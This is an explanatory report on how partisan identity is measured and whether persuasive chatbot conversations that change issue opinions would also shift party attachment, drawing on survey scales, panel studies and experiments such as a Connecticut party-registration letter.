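# Could conversational AI shift partisan identity rather than issue opinions?

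## What is partisan identity, and how is it measured?

Partisan identity is a person's sense of belonging to a political party. It differs from agreement with the party's policies, since people can agree with a party without feeling that they belong to it, or feel that they belong while disliking much of its program. A chatbot that argues with someone about a tax might therefore change that person's opinion of the tax, their attachment to a party, or both, and a survey question about the tax would not measure the attachment. Most of the concepts and survey questions in this field come from the United States, which has two major parties, and some work poorly in countries with more.

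Carol and Denise are two invented American voters who would give identical answers to any list of policy questions. Both want a higher minimum wage, legal abortion and stricter gun laws, and both vote for Democrats. Carol has thought of herself as a Democrat since childhood. She says "we" when she talks about the party, and a bad poll spoils her day. Denise compares the candidates before each election, finds that the Democrats come closer to what she wants, and votes for them without much feeling.

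Carol and Denise have the same issue opinions, meaning positions on policy questions. They may not differ much in party identification either, since both would tell an interviewer that they are Democrats. Party identification is the survey answer that places a person on a scale from strong supporter of one party to strong supporter of the other. They plainly differ in partisan identity, and probably also in affective polarization, which is the gap between warmth toward one's own party (the in-party) and warmth toward the opposing party (the out-party). Carol can't stand Republicans, while Denise thinks they are wrong about guns and otherwise fine.

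Political scientists also study two kinds of sorting. Issue sorting is the degree to which people's issue opinions line up with their party. Carol and Denise are again alike here, since every opinion they hold is a Democratic one. Social sorting is the degree to which party lines up with other identities and habits, such as religion, race, place and taste. Carol is socially sorted, since she lives in a big city, never goes to church and has few friends who vote differently. Denise is hardly sorted socially, since she sings in the choir of an evangelical church in a farming county where most of her neighbors are Republicans.

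In *I Disrespectfully Agree*, Mason (2015) argued that scholars who disagreed about whether Americans had polarized were often talking about different things. Issue positions had moved apart only modestly, while partisan bias, anger and activism had grown a good deal, leaving a nation that "agrees on many things but is bitterly divided nonetheless." She traced much of that growth to the closer alignment between party and other political identities.

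### Parties as groups

The idea that a party can matter to people as a group, apart from what it does, draws on social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in the 1970s. In this theory, a social identity is a sense of belonging to a group that has become part of how a person sees themselves. Because the group's standing is now partly their own, they want it to compare well with other groups and tend to favor it. In experiments that Mason recounts, people thought their own group was better even though researchers had sorted them at random into a "Group X" and a "Group W" and made clear that the groups were temporary and meant nothing. The favoritism grows with the strength of the identity, so researchers want to measure strength as well as membership.

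Parties give people much more reason to identify with them than Group X does. They compete directly and publicly for power on a fixed schedule, and each election ends with a winner and a loser. Huddy and Bankert (2017), in *Political Partisanship as a Social Identity*, compare partisans to sports fans, the most devoted of whom turn up even when their team is sure to lose, while lukewarm fans turn up when it is winning. They also write that most voters have a picture of the typical Democrat and the typical Republican, and choose a party by asking themselves, more or less consciously, which one they resemble. Those pictures change slowly, which would help explain why attachments outlast changes in a party's platform. In one survey they cite, 41% of partisans agreed that winning elections mattered more than policy or ideological goals in getting them engaged in politics, while 35% put policy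 first.

That 35% still matters. In a rival account, which political scientists call instrumental, party loyalty is a running tally of how well a party has performed and how close it is to the voter's own views. Scholars still disagree about how much voters' opinions cause their party loyalty. Denise fits the instrumental account, while Carol is the "expressive" voter of social identity theory. Huddy and Bankert think that most real partisanship mixes the two, and that the expressive part is stronger during campaigns than between them. The date of a survey can therefore affect how much partisan identity it finds.

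### Asking people which party they belong to

The standard measure of party attachment dates from 1952, when the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, adopted the questions it still uses. Rosema and Mayer (2020) give the wording in *Measuring party attachments with survey questionnaires*. The interviewer first asks, "Generally speaking, do you usually think of yourself as a Republican, a Democrat ..." If respondents name a party, the interviewer asks whether they are a "strong" or a "not very strong" Democrat or Republican. If they answer "independent" or have no preference, the interviewer instead asks, "Do you think of yourself as closer to the Republican or Democratic party?"

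The answers combine into seven positions, which researchers usually number from 1 to 7: strong Democrat, weak Democrat, independent leaning Democratic, pure independent, independent leaning Republican, weak Republican, strong Republican. The number carries both a direction and a strength. As *On the within-person effects of political attitudes on outgroup animosity* describes the usual procedure, anything below 4 counts as Democratic and anything above it as Republican, and strength is the distance from 4:

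strength = | position − 4 |

A strong Democrat (1) and a strong Republican (7) both have a strength of 3, and a pure independent has a strength of 0. If Carol moved from strong to weak Democrat, her strength would fall from 3 to 2.

Scholars have long disagreed about how to classify "leaners." Some count them as partisans because they behave much like weak partisans. Others, Rosema and Mayer report, count them as independents because that is what they called themselves. In *Me, Myself, and (I), (D), or (R)*, Theodoridis used an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that shows how closely people link two ideas, in this case themselves and a party. Leaners looked a lot like partisans on this test. The test agreed with the seven-point scale about which party people belonged to but not about how intensely they belonged, which is a problem for using the scale to track intensity. A person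 who moves from "weak Republican" to "independent leaning Republican" may feel less attached to the party, or may just like the label less.

Small changes in wording also affect the answers. Fewer people claim a party when the question mentions independence as an option, and in Germany far fewer did when researchers stopped reading out the parties' names. In a 2001 telephone survey in Ohio, somewhat more people identified as Republicans when "think of yourself" was replaced with "feel that you are", but a later survey in California did not reproduce the result. Surveys that word the question differently are therefore hard to compare, though this problem largely disappears when a study asks the same people the same question twice.

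The more serious weakness is that the scale is coarse. People who name a party choose between only two answers about strength, so a change in attachment shows up only if it moves someone from one label to the next. Mason used the scale because decades of ANES surveys contained nothing better, and admitted that it was a weak measure of social identity. Huddy and Bankert add that it doesn't distinguish people who feel the party is theirs from people whom its platform suits very well, since both might call themselves strong Democrats.

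### Asking people whether they belong

Social identity theory suggests a more direct approach, asking several questions about the feeling of belonging. Huddy, Mason and Aarøe (2015), in *Expressive Partisanship*, built a scale from four questions, including how often a person says "we" instead of "they" when talking about Democrats or Republicans. Mason (2018), in *Ideologues without Issues*, asked liberals and conservatives four similar questions about those labels. According to a summary by the Polarization Research Lab, a group that reviews studies in the field, she asked how important being a liberal (or a conservative) was to the person, how well the term described them, how often they said "we", and to what extent they thought of themselves as one. Replacing those labels with "Democrat" or "Republican" gives a rough idea of the party version, and none of these questions mentions a policy.

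Huddy and colleagues then tested whether the scale captured anything that issue opinions did not. Across four surveys, it predicted campaign activity, such as giving money and volunteering, much better than a measure of how strong and consistent people's issue opinions were. Some respondents also read an invented blog post that forecast long-term victory or defeat for their party. People who scored high on the identity scale became angrier at a forecast of defeat and more enthusiastic at a forecast of victory. The reaction was weaker among people with strong and consistent issue opinions, and only sometimes statistically significant. This comparison may understate the role of opinions a little, because each survey covered only a handful of issues. A voter who cared only about gun policy would have looked indifferent to policy. The researchers also could not assign partisan identity at random,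 so the surveys establish a correlation between identity and activism but not that identity causes activism.

A longer version exists for Europe. Bankert and Huddy (2019), in *Partisan Identity Scale (PIS)*, give eight statements, and respondents say whether each is true of them never or rarely (1), sometimes (2), often (3) or always (4). Four of the eight make up a short form for surveys with little room:

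- "When people criticize this party, it feels like a personal insult."
- "When I meet someone who supports this party, I feel connected."
- "When I speak about this party, I refer to them as 'my party'."
- "When people praise this party, it makes me feel good."

The remaining statements concern saying "we" when talking about the party, being curious about what others think of it, having a lot in common with its supporters, and having one's day ruined by bad polls. The score is the simple average of the eight answers. In national surveys, the mean score was 1.66 in the Netherlands, 1.79 in Sweden and 2.30 in the United Kingdom. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items, ranged from 0.83 to 0.88, above the minimum of 0.70 that researchers usually want.

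The longer scale can detect smaller changes than the standard question. Someone who answers "sometimes" to all eight statements scores 2. If two of those answers later become "often", the score rises to 18/8, or 2.25, an increase of half the standard deviation that Bankert and Huddy found among the Dutch. The same person could still choose "not very strong" on the standard question. The longer scale also predicts behavior better. In the Netherlands, the probability of voting for one's own party rose from about 0.45 at the bottom of the identity scale to 0.90 at the top, compared with a rise from 0.40 to 0.75 across the range of the traditional strength question. However, the scale works only for people who already report some attachment to a party, so experiments cannot use it to detect when someone without an attachment begins to form one.

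### Warmth toward the two parties

Affective polarization calls for feelings about two parties at once, and the usual instrument is the feeling thermometer. A 2024 survey that *The primary election study 2024 dataset on U.S. Senate primary elections* documents told respondents that 0 meant "very cold" and 100 "very warm", and asked them to rate "how warm or cold you feel" toward the Democratic Party and the Republican Party. In a two-party system the calculation is a subtraction:

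affective polarization = warmth toward in-party − warmth toward out-party

Suppose Frank, a Republican, rates his own party 80 and the Democrats 20, a gap of 60. Some weeks later he answers again. Here are three ways his feelings might have changed.

| | Own party | Other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Cooler toward his own party | 65 | 20 | 45 |
| Warmer toward the other party | 80 | 35 | 45 |
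| Cooler toward both | 65 | 5 | 60 |

A study that reported only the gap would show the same 15-point fall whether Frank had cooled toward the Republicans or warmed toward the Democrats. Only the cooling looks like weaker attachment. Partisan identity is a bond with one's own party, and that bond has not weakened if Frank comes to think better of the Democrats while still giving the Republicans 80. The gap can also miss cooling toward one's own party. In the last row, Frank has lost as much warmth toward the Republicans as in the second row, but the gap has not changed.

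The drop in Frank's thermometer rating only hints that his partisan identity has weakened. Rosema and Mayer distinguish partisan attitudes, which are evaluations of a party, from partisan identities, which are part of a person's idea of who they are, and the thermometer measures an evaluation. People can be angry with a party because they identify with it, as fans often are with their own team. The case that Frank's identity had weakened would be much stronger if his answers about "we" and "my party" showed a similar decline. The British study *Narcissism and Affective Polarization* partly addresses this problem by using separate questions to measure attachment to the in-group and animosity toward the out-group.

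Areal argues in *Beyond disdain* that dislike of a party can be an identity in its own right. He uses a three-wave survey from the 2021 German election to argue that some people define themselves by the party they reject. Rosema and Mayer doubt that hostility involves placing oneself in a group in the way the theory requires, and would treat it as an attitude. If Areal is right, a Frank who warmed toward the Democrats might lose the part of his identity that consists in not being a Democrat. His attachment to the Republicans would still have to be measured with a separate question.

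### Whom do people have in mind?

The most common criticism of the thermometer is that researchers don't know exactly what people are rating. Until 1978 the ANES asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans"; since then it has asked about the Democratic Party and the Republican Party. Morris Fiorina, a political scientist who thinks the alarm about affective polarization is overdone, quotes the ANES introduction in an essay for the Hoover Institution. The introduction asks for feelings about "some of our political leaders and other people who are in the news", so many respondents presumably think of politicians rather than ordinary party supporters.

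People rate the other party's ordinary voters higher than the party itself or its politicians. James Druckman and Matthew Levendusky randomly varied whether survey items referred to a party's voters, its politicians or the party itself, as the Polarization Research Lab describes. The *Who Do You Loathe Study* replicated their work by asking the same people the different versions. Democrats rated ordinary Republicans 25% higher than the Republican Party and 28% higher than Republican politicians. Republicans rated ordinary Democrats 43% higher than the Democratic Party and 49% higher than Democratic politicians. These are percentages of low ratings, so a Democrat who gave the Republican Party 20 would, at that average, give ordinary Republicans 25, which is still cold. The two ratings can also move separately, so *Vertical vs horizontal affective polarization* (Areal and Harteveld, 2024) distinguishes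 feelings toward politicians (vertical) from feelings toward other voters (horizontal). An experiment that made people feel warmer toward the other party's voters might leave their rating of the party unchanged.

The ANES labels only nine of the feeling thermometer's 101 positions, so in practice it works as a nine-point scale, and Rosema and Mayer judge scales with about 100 positions less reliable than scales with ten or eleven. *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (2023) examined whether the long rise in American affective polarization was an artifact of how the ANES recruits and interviews people. It found that the rise was real, although the move to online interviews had moderately inflated the figures.

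In *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale*, McMurtrie, Philipp and colleagues (2024) object that a single number for warmth is vague and leaves out the social situations in which people show hostility. Social distance items add these situations by asking how much respondents agree with statements such as "I would be upset if a close family member married a [Republican]" or "I avoid forming friendships with [Democrats]." McMurtrie and colleagues used "liberals" or "conservatives" instead because they feared that party names would make respondents think of politicians. Researchers also ask whether words like honest, patriotic or selfish describe the other side, and how much respondents trust it.

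These measures overlap but are not interchangeable. McMurtrie and colleagues review data from Druckman and Levendusky in which the thermometer, trait and trust ratings correlated with one another at 0.44 to 0.63. The social distance items correlated only loosely with the rest, although several later studies found stronger correlations. A person can feel cold toward Republicans in general but not mind having one as a son-in-law. In *Affective polarization in a word*, Kiesel and Amlani (2025) asked people to describe each party's voters in one word and then rate how positive or negative they meant it to be. The ratings tracked the existing measures closely, and the words gave some idea of the reasons for them.

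### More than two parties

Subtraction fails where there are many parties, because there is no single out-party to subtract. There may be no single in-party either: in a German study that Rosema and Mayer cite, about half of the partisans identified with two or more parties. Wagner, in *Affective polarization in multiparty systems*, offered the replacement that *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* calls the most common. It starts from a question in which people rate every party from 0 (strongly dislike) to 10 (strongly like), and it measures how widely a person's ratings spread, giving large parties more weight than small ones. With v for a party's share of the vote and "like" for the person's rating of it, the formula is:

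mean = Σ (v × like)

spread = √ Σ v × (like − mean)²

Suppose a country has two large parties, each with 40% of the vote, and a small one with 20%. A voter who rates both large parties 8 and the small one 2 has a weighted mean of 6.8 and a spread of 2.4. A voter who rates one large party and the small party 8, and the other large party 2, has a mean of 5.6 and a spread of 2.9. Both voters dislike one party by the same amount, but the second counts as more polarized because the disliked party has a larger share of the vote. With only two parties of equal size, the spread is half the difference between the two ratings, so the American measure is close to a special case.

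Wagner applied the measure to 166 elections in 51 countries. The formula does not require anyone to name a party as their own, which is useful where many people have none. For the same reason, the spread alone cannot show whether a person has cooled toward the party they feel closest to. The Polarization Research Lab describes a variant that measures the average distance from the party a person likes most. Like Frank's gap, this distance shrinks whether the favorite's rating falls or the other parties' ratings rise, so researchers need the separate ratings to tell which happened.

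## If AI changes opinions on issues, does party identity follow?

Party identity would probably shift slightly and slowly, mostly among people who care about the issue and know where the parties stand on it. This answer is tentative because political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether party loyalty produces opinions or the reverse. Most of their evidence comes from surveys of Americans, and very little from experiments that changed someone's opinion and then checked how attached that person still felt to a party.

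### Two accounts of party loyalty

In *The American Voter* (1960), Angus Campbell and colleagues described party identification as an enduring attachment to a group, much like a religious affiliation. In their account, people see political events through a "perceptual screen" that favors their own party, and they adopt the party's positions on new issues. Highton and Kam (2011) recount in *The Long-Term Dynamics of Partisanship and Issue Orientations* that the public opinion scholar Philip Converse called this a reversal of democratic theory, which treats a party as a means to get policies. He thought the party mattered more to most voters than the policies did.

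Donald Green, Bradley Palmquist and Eric Schickler renewed this argument in their book *Partisan Hearts and Minds* (2002). Green says in PsyPost's *Contrary to popular belief, party identification remained remarkably stable amid Trump's rise* that party identification "tends to change very gradually over the course of one's adult ..." The three accept that issues can change it, especially issues that people connect with prominent social groups, but they doubt that a recession or an unpopular president changes it much.

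Part of the case made by Green and his collaborators is statistical. A person who wavers between "weak Democrat" and "independent leaning Democratic" may give different answers in two interviews without having changed. When they corrected for this random error, party identification looked even more stable, which left less change for issues to explain. Other researchers have since made the same correction to issue opinions, and those look more stable too.

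The rival account is the running tally, in which policy preferences come before party identity and grow out of people's circumstances and values. Morris Fiorina published its best-known version in 1981 and still defends it in *What About Affective Polarization?* (Fiorina 2024). His main evidence is that the share of Americans who identified as Democrats fell from 52% in 1964 to 40% in 1972, while racial issues and the Vietnam War split the party's coalition. If party identity were a group attachment like religion, that share should not have fallen by almost a quarter in eight years.

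The fall in Democratic identification from its 1964 level is weaker evidence than it looks, because 1964 was a peak. Measured from 1960, when 47% identified as Democrats, the fall is only 7 points. We also can't tell from national totals whether voters changed their opinions, or kept them and decided that the party no longer fitted. Fiorina asks why, if party has become such a consuming identity, fewer than 60% of Americans now claim one, compared with three quarters in the mid-twentieth century. That is a fair question, but it has less force if many "leaners" are partisans who dislike the label.

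### Following the same people for years

Panels, which are surveys that interview the same people repeatedly, allow researchers to see which changes first. The usual method fits two equations:

party now = a × party before + b × opinions before

opinions now = c × opinions before + d × party before

If b is above zero, people with conservative opinions drifted toward the Republicans, compared with people who started at the same point on the party scale but held more liberal opinions. If d is above zero, Republicans' opinions drifted in a conservative direction, compared with Democrats who started with the same opinions. The results are standardized, so a b of 0.2 means that a person whose opinions were one standard deviation more conservative at the first interview stood, on average, 0.2 standard deviations further toward the Republicans at the next.

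Carsey and Layman (2006), in *Changing Sides or Changing Minds?*, argued that some people change their party to match their opinions, while others change their opinions to match their party. They used a panel of Americans from 1992, 1994 and 1996, with questions on abortion, government services and government help for African Americans. They expected people to change party to match an opinion only if they knew that the parties differed on the issue and cared about it. People who knew about the difference but did not care about the issue should change their opinion to match their party, and people who did not know about the difference should do neither. The panel data strongly supported these predictions.

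Even so, party had the larger effect among the people most likely to change sides, according to coefficients Highton and Kam report from this work. Highton and Kam's own study followed Americans who were high school seniors in 1965 and were interviewed again in 1973, 1982 and 1997. The table shows both sets of results. The Carsey and Layman rows cover only people who cared about the issue and knew the parties' positions, and the Highton and Kam rows combine seven policy questions.

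| Panel | Effect of party on later opinions | Effect of opinions on later party |
|---|---|---|
| Carsey and Layman, 1992–96, abortion | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Carsey and Layman, 1992–96, government services | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Carsey and Layman, 1992–96, help for African Americans | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Highton and Kam, 1973–82 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Highton and Kam, 1982–97 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

In the 1970s, then, people's opinions followed their party identity, and after 1982 the same people's party identity followed their opinions. (The two negative figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero.) Highton and Kam suspect that the parties caused the change. Democrats and Republicans in Congress moved apart much faster from the 1980s on and took opposite sides on cultural issues such as abortion, so voters had more to react to. In national surveys, people gave an average of just under two issue-related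 reasons for liking or disliking the parties in 1972 and almost three in 2000. They gave slightly fewer reasons of other kinds.

Carsey and Layman found that in the mid-1990s party identity shaped issue opinions more than the reverse, but Highton and Kam found the opposite for a period that includes those years. One possible explanation is that opinions need many years to weaken an attachment to a party, and Carsey and Layman used a short panel that interviewed people around national elections, when party is on people's minds. Highton and Kam also considered several issues at once, while Carsey and Layman took one at a time. If opinions do change party identity slowly, an experiment that measured party identity an hour or a month after a persuasive conversation would miss most of the effect.

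The long panel is limited to one graduating class, without those who left school early, and only 795 people enter the analysis. A religious conversion or a divorce could also have changed someone's opinions first and their party later, and in these equations it would look as if the change in opinions had caused the change in party.

Levendusky used panel data to study people who brought their party and ideology into line between 1994 and 1996, and found that 75% did so by changing where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative. The remaining quarter is not negligible. But Levendusky did not correct for random error in the answers, and an ideological label is vaguer than an opinion about abortion.

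### Following the leader

Research on how voters respond to politicians also supports the group account. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, used panel data to reexamine four cases in which campaigns or news coverage had apparently made voters judge politicians by a particular issue. He concluded that many voters had instead learned where the politicians stood and then changed their own opinions. Lenz (2012), in *Follow the Leader?*, extended the argument to several countries, concluding that people often pick a politician first and adopt the politician's policies afterward.

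Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, found an unusually clean way to test this, because Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. They randomly divided 1,300 Americans into three groups. One group only answered questions about issues such as immigration, guns and health care. Another first learned of a liberal position Trump had taken, and the third of a conservative one. In an example from *Does political party trump ideology?*, a news article from the researchers' university, BYU, respondents given the liberal version read that Trump backed a minimum wage above $10 an hour, and then said whether they supported or opposed one.

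Many respondents moved toward whichever position they had heard attributed to Trump. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and, more surprisingly, self-described conservatives were the most likely to follow him, even when he took a liberal position. According to *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope also found a similar but weaker effect among Democrats when the cue came from Barack Obama.

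This is good evidence that loyalty can change opinions. It is much weaker evidence about the reverse effect, because Barber and Pope did not change anyone's opinion by argument and then ask about their party. Loyalty to Trump may also differ from loyalty to the Republican Party.

### Do people dislike opponents or their policies?

Experiments on party dislike have produced a sharper disagreement. Orr and Huber (2020), in *The Policy Basis of Measured Partisan Animosity in the United States*, asked people to rate invented strangers. The Polarization Research Lab gives the example of a South Carolinian who liked watching sports, was a Democrat and wanted the federal government to make guns easier to buy. The researchers randomly chose each stranger's party and policy position, and whether respondents saw one or both.

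When respondents saw only a person's party or only their policy position, a shared party raised their rating of that person 71% as much as a shared policy position. When they saw both, the effect of party fell by about 52% and the effect of policy by only about 10%, so a shared party raised the rating a little over a third as much as a shared policy position. Respondents, even strong partisans, liked someone from the other party who agreed with them on policy more than someone from their own party who disagreed.

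Orr and Huber also asked people to imagine seating guests at a friend's wedding and to choose, from a list, three facts to learn about each guest. About a fifth asked for the guests' party. When the list also included policy preferences, requests for party fell by 30%. Many people apparently wanted to know a guest's party mainly as a clue to the guest's policy views.

A policy position can also signal party loyalty. A Democrat reading about another Democrat who wants looser gun laws may think "I disagree," or may think "this person isn't really one of us." Dias and Lelkes (2021), in *The Nature of Affective Polarization*, designed four experiments to separate these reactions. They compared "branded" policies, which people strongly associate with one party, with "unbranded" policies that were about as prominent but had no such association. Learning a stranger's position on a branded policy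 nearly erased the effect of the stranger's party on participants' feelings toward them, while an unbranded policy reduced that effect by only about a third. When the researchers randomly tied an unbranded policy to a party, its effect became more like that of a branded one. Dias and Lelkes concluded that party dislike comes mainly from identity, and that people care about branded policies largely because they signal loyalty.

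Two replies favor policy. Grady Anderson, a student at Florida State University, objected that researchers had been choosing the policies themselves. For a conference-style poster, *Policy, Not Partisanship, Drives Affective Polarization*, he sampled 50 policies from a list of 261 and showed 2,822 people six strangers each. Party never mattered more than policy, and the weight of each depended on how important the policy was to the respondent. That fits Carsey and Layman's point about how much people care about an issue. Orr, Fowler and Huber (2023), in *Is affective polarization driven by identity, loyalty, or substance?*, argued that earlier results are also consistent with people caring only about policy. They showed that it is hard to change respondents' beliefs about a stranger's party without also changing their beliefs about the stranger's policies. When loyalty and policy agreement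 conflicted, their respondents cared much more about agreement.

The two camps' findings differ less than their conclusions do. Dias and Lelkes themselves found that policy preferences had a larger total effect on thermometer ratings than party did, and about the same effect on how close people wanted to be to the stranger. It seems safe to say that real disagreement about policy accounts for a substantial part of party dislike, at least a third of the party label's effect in these experiments. It is still unclear how much of the rest comes from identity.

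But all of these respondents were judging strangers. A voter might dislike Republicans only because of their policies and still be a Democrat because her parents were. The experiments are therefore better evidence about affective polarization than about partisan identity.

### What each account predicts for a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot convinces Carol and Denise that stricter gun laws don't work. Both have been Democrats who agreed with the party on every issue, Carol because of a lifelong attachment to it and Denise because its program suits her.

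If party is mainly a group attachment, Carol's new opinion about guns should have almost no effect on her sense of being a Democrat, whether measured a day or a year later. She may even return to her old view the next time she hears a Democratic leader she trusts argue for gun control, as Lenz, like Barber and Pope, would expect.

If party identity is a running tally, Denise should think slightly less of the Democrats, because they now agree with her on one issue fewer. She still agrees with them on everything else, so she will probably keep voting for them. Her feelings about Republicans could change more, because guns were her one real complaint about them and the chatbot has removed it. Her affective polarization might fall noticeably while her attachment to the Democrats, which was never strong, hardly changes.

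Carsey and Layman's findings suggest that Denise's new opinion can affect her party loyalty only if she knows that the parties disagree about guns and cares about the issue. On an obscure question, such as how to regulate freight railroads, she may not know where the parties stand, so a chatbot could change her mind completely without giving her any reason to reconsider her party. If the chatbot tells her that Republicans already hold the view it is arguing for, she may warm to them if she cares about railroads, or reject the argument because it conflicts with her party's position if she doesn't.

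### How large would the spillover be?

Spillover is a change in party identity or party feeling that a change in an issue opinion causes. A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a voter has opinions on ten issues, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and that all ten count equally toward her average position. A chatbot moves her by 10 points on one of them, which is about as much as some chatbots have managed in tests. Suppose also that each point of average position is worth 0.3 points of warmth toward her party. Then:

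change in average position = 10 ÷ 10 = 1 point

change in party feeling = 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 points

A voter who rated her party 80 on a feeling thermometer would now rate it 79.7. People answer in whole numbers, so the change would be visible only in an average over a great many people.

These numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, and the assumption of equal weights matters most. The next table keeps the slope at 0.3 and varies the other assumptions.

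| What the chatbot changes | Change in average position | Change in party feeling |
|---|---|---|
| One issue of ten, equal weights, by 10 points | 1 | 0.3 |
| One issue that counts for half of the average, by 10 points | 5 | 1.5 |
| All ten issues, by 10 points each | 10 | 3 |

Published slopes give some guidance on whether 0.3 is reasonable. They are standardized and mostly concern the seven-point party scale, so using them here assumes that opinions and party feeling are about equally spread out. On that assumption, Highton and Kam's coefficient for 1982–97 implies that a one-point change in average position shifts party feeling by about 0.2 points after fifteen years. If the new opinion lasted another fifteen years and nothing else changed, the total shift would be about 0.3 points (0.195 + 0.635 × 0.195, where 0.635 is the share of the earlier party change that persists). Their coefficient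 for 1973–82 implies no spillover.

Carsey and Layman's coefficients give larger figures. Each describes a single issue, so it does not need to be divided by ten, and a 10-point shift in opinion implies a shift in party identity of between 0.6 points (abortion) and 1.4 points (help for African Americans). These estimates apply only to people who cared about the issue and knew where the parties stood. Even for them, the estimates are probably too high, because people who are conservative on one issue tend to be conservative on others, so the coefficient for one issue includes some of the influence of issues left out of the model.

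A reasonable range for the effect of one persuasive conversation on party identity is therefore zero to about one point. The lower half seems more likely to me, since the slopes describe opinions that people held for years, and an opinion that fades within weeks has little time to affect it.

### Persuasion can lower issue sorting while attachment stays the same

Persuasion can easily change issue sorting, even though party identity may hardly move. In this example, Carol, Denise, Frank and another invented Republican, Gail, each have opinions on ten issues. A chatbot talks each of them out of one opinion that matched their party. The last column gives their scores on the eight-statement partisan identity scale, which runs from 1 to 4.

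| Voter | Party | Matching opinions before | Matching opinions after | Identity score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | Democrat | 10 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Denise | Democrat | 10 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Frank | Republican | 8 | 7 | 3.0 |
| Gail | Republican | 8 | 7 | 2.0 |

Before the conversations, 36 of the 40 opinions (90%) matched the holder's party. Afterward, 32 (80%) did. A researcher who measured partisanship by issue sorting would report that the chatbot had made these voters less partisan, even though Carol still says "we" about the Democrats and a bad poll still spoils Frank's day.

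The chatbot could also have raised sorting. If it had persuaded Frank and Gail to adopt the Republican position on the two issues where each disagreed with the party, all 40 opinions would have matched the person's party, again with no change in anyone's attachment. Lower sorting might eventually loosen party ties, if opinions shape party identity over fifteen years, as Highton and Kam's later results suggest. The table would then show the start of a slow process, but only a later fall in the identity scores would confirm it.

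### Identity can move while every opinion stays put

Carol and Denise hold the same opinions but feel very differently about the Democrats, so opinions can't fully determine attachment. Carol could become more like Denise over a few years. She might move to another city, lose touch with her politically active friends and stop caring how the party polls, while still wanting every policy she wanted before. Huddy and Bankert describe how ties to religious, ethnic and other groups associated with a party create an emotional attachment to it and help keep that attachment stable. When those ties change, a person's attachment can change too.

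This is possible under the running tally too. The tally includes a voter's own opinions, where she thinks the party stands, and how well she thinks it has governed. In the earlier calculation, a chatbot moved a voter 10 points away from her party on one issue. Suppose it instead convinces her that the party has moved 10 points away from her. The average distance between them grows by the same 1 point, and her feeling about the party falls by the same 0.3 points. A survey of her issue opinions would detect the persuasion in the earlier case but not in this one.

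*Party Identification in the Age of Obama* (Tucker et al., 2018) found that, in a long-running panel of Americans, shifts in party identification accompanied changes in how people evaluated the two parties and the president. People can revise these evaluations after a scandal, a war or an impressive speech without reconsidering any policy. The panel can't establish that the evaluations changed first, but in an experiment with a chatbot, party feeling also moved without a matching change in opinions.

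Here too, issue sorting can't replace a measure of identity. If Denise began to call herself a Republican because everyone in her choir does, her ten Democratic opinions would no longer match her party, and sorting among the four voters would fall from 90% to 65%. But if Carol's identity score dropped from 3.5 to 1.5 and she still called herself a Democrat, sorting would stay at 90%.

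## How far has partisan identity moved in experiments without chatbots?

Experiments have changed partisan identity only a little, and few researchers have tried to change it. Most studies instead target feelings toward the other party, which change more easily. A friendly twelve-minute conversation can raise them by 9 points on the feeling thermometer. Two experiments, one in Connecticut and one in England, strengthened some people's ties to their own party. Any chatbot effect can be compared with these results and with how much party attachment changes when nobody is trying to change it.

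### How much does party identification change by itself?

Partisan identity changes very little over a few months or a couple of years. Donald Green and a coauthor analyzed three American panels from the Trump era, which had asked people the seven-point party identification question six, nine and 24 times, respectively. PsyPost reports that the answers were remarkably stable in the short term. Green says in an article on Nordot, a news platform, that the researchers were surprised to find party attachments about as stable as in panels from the 1950s onward. Small changes added up over longer periods.

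Party identification has also been stable outside the United States. Schickler and Green (1997), in *The Stability of Party Identification in Western Democracies*, analyzed eight panels from Britain, Canada and Germany and found it extremely stable in all but the most recent Canadian data.

Tucker et al. note that scholars disagree about whether the observed short-term changes are real. An experiment avoids much of this dispute because random error and national events affect the treated and control groups alike. The difference between the groups is therefore a fair estimate of the treatment's effect, although a small study can still miss a small effect.

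### A letter that changed party identification

The clearest experimental change in party identification came from a letter about party registration, tested in *Party Affiliation, Partisanship, and Political Beliefs* (Gerber, Huber and Washington, 2009). In Connecticut, only voters registered with a party may vote in its primary. In January 2008, shortly before the presidential primaries, the researchers interviewed voters there who had registered with neither party. They selected 1,540 who did not call themselves Democrats or Republicans but felt closer to one of the two parties.

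A random half of these leaners received a letter that the researchers had prepared with state election officials, along with a blank registration form. The letter gave the primary date, reminded recipients that they had no party affiliation and explained that they would need one to vote in the primaries. It favored neither party and contained no argument about policy.

In June, the researchers reinterviewed as many of these people as they could. Among those reached, the letter had raised registration with the party they leaned toward by 7.2 percentage points. It had also made them 7 to 8 points more likely to call themselves Democrats or Republicans, whichever they had leaned toward in January. On the seven-point scale, recipients had moved about 0.23 points toward their party, equivalent to nearly one in four moving one step, from "leaning" to "not very strong." That is about 4% of the scale's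 length. The spillover onto partisan identity from a chatbot that changed someone's opinion on one issue would probably be several times smaller, at less than 1%.

This is rare evidence of identification moving first. Unlike a panel study, the experiment assigned the letter at random, and the letter gave no one a reason to reconsider an issue. Gerber and colleagues found that recipients' answers about the Iraq war, taxes on the rich, the economy and unemployment did not move toward their party's side, but their reported and planned votes and their ratings of the two parties did, by about a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). The researchers could not prove that identification changed first, but it is hard to see how a letter about registration could have changed the votes and ratings directly.

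Their preferred explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. Someone who has just signed up as a Democrat would rather not think badly of the Democrats. There is evidence against a rival explanation, that campaigns saw the new registrations and sent these people party material. The state did not update its voter file until late April, and recipients of the letter reported no more contact with campaigns than anyone else. The letter also made people who leaned toward neither party roughly 10 points more likely to remain pure independents, perhaps because deciding not to register was a commitment too.

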